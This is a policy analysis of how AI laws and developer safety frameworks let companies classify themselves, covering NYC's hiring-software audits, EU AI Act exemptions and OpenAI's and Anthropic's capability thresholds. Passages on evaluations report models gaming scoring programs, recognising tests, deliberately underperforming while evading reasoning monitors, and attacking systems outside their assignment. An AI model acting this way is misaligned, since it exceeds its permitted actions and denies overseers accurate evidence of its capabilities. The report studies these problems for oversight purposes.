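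California's legislature anticipated some of these problems and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that the law applies. It can only make recommendations, so the compute and revenue thresholds stay the same until the legislature changes them.

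### Federal attempts to override the state laws

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their most advanced models in all three states. The federal government has been trying to limit such laws since before California passed its own.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026 despite the administration's strong opposition (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

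The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year was a statute.

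The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

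If that ban applied to all AI developers, it would create a new coverage gap. States could not impose these duties on developers of distilled models below 10²⁶, and the federal law would not cover those developers either.

On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the ban with a federal minimum. Her proposal would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act does, which would probably preserve Illinois' audits if the federal audit requirements were weaker. She has not released the full text, and someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

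*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the arguments at a conference on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warned that states could adopt conflicting definitions and impose especially heavy costs on small businesses. That concern applies less to these three laws, which use the same thresholds and spare most small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that a three-year ban would stop states from responding to new risks. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association has also asked Congress to preserve state authority, though the association wants the federal government to oversee national risks.

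Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, as the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) forecast in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may still act faster than Congress.

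## Exemptions that depend on how an AI system is used

Some AI laws apply to particular uses of a system instead of setting a threshold for compute or revenue. New York City regulates software that plays a large enough part in hiring. The EU's AI Act imposes heavy duties on systems used for hiring, lending, policing and other sensitive purposes, but exempts systems that do only minor tasks. Under both laws, the company that would bear the duties is the first to decide whether they apply.

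In New York, the same software can be covered at one company and exempt at another, just as OSHA's retail exemption could apply to one ammonia dealer but not to another with identical tanks.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates. An employer may use such a tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

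The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using this tool as long as it publishes the figure. But federal law still applies, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can read the published audit.

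### When software "substantially assists" a decision

The law covers only software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" a human's discretionary decisions. In ordinary English, that phrase could include any score a recruiter takes seriously. The department's final rules, issued in April 2023 after two rounds of public comment, limited it to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement.

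Suppose an employer bases its decision 40 per cent on a software score, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on experience. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, it reduces the score's weight by only a quarter, but the audit, publication and notice requirements no longer apply. They also would not apply if the three weights were equal.

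If the employer actually gives the score less weight, a biased score will do less damage. But the interview may also be biased, and no law requires the employer to publish an audit of its interviewers. Applicants gain nothing if the employer changes only its written description of the process.

The weight a recruiter gives a score is also hard to verify. A recruiter who reads a CV and glances at a score may not know how much each mattered. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, the score alone seems to have eliminated the other 950, which should bring the software under the law. But the employer could answer that its recruiters consider the whole application and are free to read further down the list.

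The 2024 paper *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* says employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, which slightly overstates their discretion.

An employer that wrongly treats its software as exempt is breaking the law, and the city can fine it $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the employer does not have to record its reasoning or tell the city what it decided.

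### The search for published audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers were complying. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of these employers had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

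The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs open at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues explain why they could not infer mass disobedience from these figures. An employer with no published audit might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the rules exempt. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have received a bad audit and kept it private. The documents might also exist where the students could not find them, on an obscure web page or in an email sent only to applicants.

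Some of these employers would be complying and others would not, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They knew that 18 of the 391 employers had published audits, but not how many the law required to do so. The publication rate would be 90 per cent if the law covered only 20 of the employers, and 6 per cent if it covered 300.

Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about missing documents. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check. Another employer said it used such software elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use it for New York jobs. This is a clear case of avoidance, and it protects applicants in New York from a biased tool, though not applicants in other cities.

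The published audits were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who worked for auditing firms said that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer in New York had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the software.

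Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for non-compliance at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

More audits had appeared by early November 2024, when Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. The count still includes only employers and vendors that chose to disclose audits, so it does not show how many others should have done so.

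### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish audits.

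A technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the audit's figures. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to check how the city handled complaints, staff routed only three correctly.

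Two complaints are weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants cannot complain about software they do not know exists, and the employers most likely to break the law are the least likely to tell them about it. The 17 problems show that the city missed violations it could have investigated, but not how many employers were lawfully exempt.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better handling of complaints will help only a little if employers still keep no record of deciding that they are exempt.

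### The EU exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. These rules depend on what a system is for, whereas Article 51 classifies general-purpose models partly by training compute.

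Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. A provider can claim the exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions:

| The system is intended to | Example |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents by type |
| Improve the result of work that a person has finished | Polishing the wording of a letter |
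| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging marks that differ from a teacher's usual pattern |
| Prepare for an assessment | Translating documents before an official reads them |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will perform at work.

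A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system or puts it into use, and give the document to national authorities if they ask. It must also register the system in an EU database. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties, it can fine the provider and require it to comply.

### A CV-sorting tool under Article 6(3)

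Suppose a company sells software that sorts CVs. The company first checks the list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, and in particular filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Sorting CVs falls under that entry, so the software is high-risk unless the exemption applies.

The company then checks whether the software profiles applicants. Software that predicts how well each applicant would do the job and ranks them is profiling them, so it is high-risk and the company does not need to consider the four conditions.

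If the software only copies each applicant's degrees, job titles and dates into a standard form, it does not evaluate anyone. This looks like a narrow procedural task, so the company can probably claim the exemption.

A harder case is software that puts CVs mentioning a nursing licence in one pile and the rest in another. The company could call this preparation, since a recruiter makes the decision. A regulator could reply that the software filters applications, and that if the recruiter never reads the second pile, the software has in effect rejected everyone in it. A qualified nurse who described her licence in unusual words might be in that pile. They could also disagree about whether checking for a licence counts as evaluating a person.

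An employer can avoid New York's law by giving the ranking software's output less weight than the interview, but under the EU Act the software remains high-risk because it still profiles applicants. The EU test also usually applies once, to the seller's intended purpose, so each customer does not have to classify the software itself.

The seller still has some freedom to choose a favourable description, and might call a ranking an "organisational aid". The profiling exception limits the effect of this, because a regulator can examine what the software calculates as well as how the seller describes it.

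There is little evidence on how many systems will be difficult to classify. In 2023 appliedAI, a German AI initiative, assessed 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, and found the other 40 per cent unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The systems were not a random sample. The study also predates the final wording of Article 6(3), which may have settled some of the unclear cases and created others.

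### Changes to the high-risk rules in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several parts of the high-risk rules before most of them had started to apply.

The Commission had proposed to abolish registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3). The final regulation kept the requirement but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they offer it. They must still name the condition they rely on, so a journalist could find out that a seller claims its CV-sorting tool does a preparatory task, but not why. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

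Under the amended Act, a customer who turns an exempt system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a form-filling tool to rank applicants, takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally supply documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not change the system into a high-risk one. Sellers therefore have good reason to include this prohibition in their terms, even if they expect some customers to ignore it.

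A separate part of the Act covers AI in products such as lifts and toys. Such a system can be high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Union narrowed the definition so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, quality control or similar purposes unrelated to safety do not count.

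This gives the manufacturer's description more influence, but under the regulation a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. For example, software that parks a lift where passengers are likely to need it is there for convenience, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

The regulation also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

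According to Mondaq, the new category of mid-sized companies covers firms with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These firms can use a simpler form for technical documentation, and their maximum fines are lower. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a mid-sized one. A mid-sized firm with €100 million in turnover therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million, which would rise to €15 million if it outgrew the category.

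That is a sharp increase, but it probably gives the firm little reason to stay small, since it pays the higher fine only if it breaks the rules and an authority penalises it. Being small does not exempt the firm's software either, so its ranking tool is still high-risk.

The change with the most immediate effect was a delay to the high-risk duties. Duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The delay also postponed Article 6(3), so there is no record yet of how providers use it.

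Systems on the market before the start date get a longer exemption. The high-risk duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A company could launch CV-ranking software in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without taking on these duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

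Exempting products released before a deadline until they undergo major changes gives companies a reason to release them early and then avoid major improvements, including some that might make them safer. Hiring software may need frequent updates to stay competitive, which would limit how long a company could benefit from the exemption.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is a fair description of the shorter registration form, but less so of the new treatment of machinery and safety components, which changes what the Act covers.

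### The case for letting companies classify themselves

If regulators had to approve every exemption claim in advance, they would need far more staff. Suppose providers submitted 10,000 systems and each took two working days to review. At 220 working days a year, the reviews would occupy about 90 officials for a full year, not counting any inspections of high-risk systems. Sellers of harmless translation software would wait in the same queue as sellers of software that ranks job applicants.

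Companies also know more about their own systems than a regulator does. An employer knows whether its recruiters follow the score, and a software company knows what its product calculates. Wright and colleagues accept that regulators commonly let companies decide whether a rule applies to them. They object that Local Law 144 combines this discretion with enforcement that depends on disclosure.

The same knowledge makes it easy for a company to choose the classification that costs it least. It may do so honestly, since phrases such as "preparatory task" leave room for disagreement. If a regulator sees only the companies that classify themselves as covered, it will learn nothing about the rest.

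The EU's approach is better in this respect because a provider that claims the exemption has to leave a record. An authority could search the database for hiring software, request the assessments and test a few of the products. A provider that neither complies nor registers would still be hard to find, and the shorter form will make it harder for outsiders to spot weak claims.

New York City could adopt a similar requirement at modest cost. Employers that use scoring software but consider it exempt could file a short statement naming the software and explaining how they use the score. The city could use these statements to choose employers to inspect, and researchers could distinguish employers that claim an exemption from those that have disclosed nothing. Some employers might lie or fail to file, but if an inspector found the software in use, that violation would be much easier to prove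 than how much a recruiter relied on the software.

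## Capability thresholds that developers measure themselves

New York City lets employers decide whether its hiring law covers their software, but the city wrote the law. Each of the leading AI developers writes its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses the tests, runs them on its own model and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both require stronger safeguards once a model gains an ability they describe. This avoids a major weakness of compute thresholds, because a small distilled model with that ability meets the threshold however little computation its training took.

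### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help once connected to equipment |
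| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

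Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert testing or a laboratory study.

The group considers the scores but also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

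OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

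OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It has to announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them. A chemical plant, however, has to keep inspecting its pipes even if a neighboring plant stops inspecting its own.

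### How much help is significant

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can write, unaided, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it meets the alternative test in the table. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI gives no number for "many", and experts can disagree about whether a system is hardened.

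Anthropic's main biological threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons, and a higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new ones. According to the wording reproduced in hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

If 5 per cent of novices can complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task without the model and 10 per cent can with it, the model has doubled their chance of success, but nine in ten still fail. Someone has to decide whether that is significant help and whether success at a harmless task is good evidence of the ability to make a weapon, while an inspector weighing ammonia doesn't have to make either judgment.

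Testers can also get very different scores from the same model. If a model writes a working exploit in 10 per cent of attempts, and the tester can recognise one that works, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

A test that allows only one attempt may badly understate the danger, because an attacker can try 20 times. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques like allowing repeated attempts. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

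### Declaring a threshold as a precaution

Coal operators who took their own dust samples had an obvious reason to get low readings. AI developers have several times found that their own models were not harmless, even though they seem to have a similar reason to find that they are.

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards its policy required for dangerous biological abilities, although it was unsure whether the model had them, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. That December OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) attributes this to a rise in the company's models' best score on a hacking exercise, from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and,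 as a precaution, treated it as High.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, met the CB-1 threshold but not the CB-2 threshold. It had judged the same of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, but still introduced protections against both kinds of risk.

In November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

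These decisions count against the expectation that companies will always game their own tests. A high rating does bring burdens. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring it introduced for its most capable models adds about 20 per cent to the computation being monitored.

A high capability rating doesn't usually stop a company from selling a model, and it can be good advertising. A bank looking for flaws in its own software may prefer the model that is best at finding them. A coal operator, by contrast, gained nothing from being known for high dust levels. Developers' precautionary ratings therefore show that they will accept extra safeguards, but not that they would give a model a rating that kept it off the market.

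Treating a model as dangerous until tests rule that out also corrects a bias in how companies read weak evidence. A company that requires strong proof that a model has crossed a threshold will tend to conclude from poor tests that it has not. gentic.news argues for intermediate warning levels, so that uncertainty would similarly lead to more caution.

A cautious rating doesn't protect anyone if the safeguards are off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters for biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

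### Astra's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in any category. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and set out the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took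 full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The expert examples cover a browser and an operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether success on a few targets implied success on many, and it chose the stricter answer.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale work on its models continued under stricter controls. OpenAI then announced, both on the same day, that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Its framework would have required a complete halt if the company had accepted the rating while it lacked adequate safeguards, but the timing of the announcements meant there was no such period.

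This may have been a sensible way to handle an uncertain result. OpenAI slowed down before it was sure, and in a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But a company that can choose when to make the finding can also delay it until its safeguards are finished. Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

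In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Three estimates for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

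A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key or changing the program that marks its work. The estimate of the model's capability is higher if these attempts are scored as successes rather than failures. Cheating doesn't show that the model can do the task, which is a reason to score it as a failure, but breaking into the marking program may be the kind of skill a cybersecurity test is meant to measure.

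The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether Sol crossed it would have depended only on the scoring rule. A company that chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose whether its model crossed the threshold. METR didn't treat the figures as robust, and it published all of them, which is more useful than publishing only one.

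Tests also stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had reached that point by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is. In February the company had said that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that a task is artificial and behave differently than in ordinary use. It might avoid cheating because the scenario looks like a trap, or do badly at a dangerous task that it could complete. Either way, the developer gets a reassuring result that doesn't carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

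OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in testing, Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, even though they read its written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows that Astra can do this but not that it tends to. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

Under its framework, OpenAI should respond to a model's deliberate underperformance by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Both are difficult if nobody can detect the underperformance.

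A mine operator had to interfere with the sampler to get a false reading, but an AI developer can get one from an honest test because the model can behave differently when it is being tested.

### Anthropic's revisions to its thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to stop or slow down if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Version 3.0 dropped that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

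GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to protections such as filters and access controls when its models reach the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But it now merely recommends that developers at certain thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Some of these recommendations had previously been Anthropic's own commitments.

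Anthropic's (2026) stated reasons were to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. According to gentic.news, Anthropic also argued that tests may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones.

An unclear test result is a good reason to publish a fuller risk assessment, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to stop, since Anthropic could have promised to stop whenever it could not rule out the danger. A better argument for dropping the promise is that if the most careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead. That argument has some force, but it applies to almost any safeguard that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

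Anthropic revised the policy again in April to clarify the AI research threshold, which could have meant that AI had doubled either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the pace of progress. That is probably harder to double, because progress also depends on computing power, which more productive researchers don't automatically get.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, aiming to match the danger more closely. The commentator thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording tests only whether a model can replace scarce human expertise.

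An earlier change looks more convenient for Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for its higher safeguards so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Later that month, it activated those safeguards for Claude Opus 4. OSHA could not have changed a standard this way, because it must first give notice and take comments.

Anthropic has slowed down despite its weaker promise. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models by 30 November 2026. But the pause was voluntary, and the company could choose to end it.

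### Outside evaluators

Outsiders now check some of these judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and thought it gave little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic's own reviewers had accepted an argument that outsiders found weak, though this doesn't show that the risk was high.

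In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

METR then studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Five days later Anthropic filed its finding that it had met the AI research threshold. Because the company had already warned investors that it might soon do so, METR's report probably did not cause the decision, but it gave outsiders some independent evidence on the same question.

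METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic removed details from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

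The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own test, which gave the models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The two results can both be right because the tests differed, but OpenAI's alone would have been much more reassuring about Astra.

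Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could see failed tests and internal disagreements that are never published. But they can do little about a decision they disagree with unless they are free to publish their objections or a regulator will consider them.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, but no court can enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that even one company breaking its commitments would put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

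### When a framework becomes enforceable

California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and New York will be able to do so from January. Illinois will also require yearly audits. A developer can still change its framework, but California requires it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Under these laws, developers can therefore revise a threshold openly more easily than they can ignore it.

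Legal requirements don't necessarily apply to the policy that a company is best known for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate documents, and OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy and objects that it contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known policy without violating the framework that a state enforces.

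The EU's AI Act legally requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company can't remove that duty by rewriting its own thresholds. Its tests will still provide much of the evidence about whether it has complied.

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress go further and require tests run by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait in the meantime. Amodei's proposal would also allow a model's training or use to be blocked if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.
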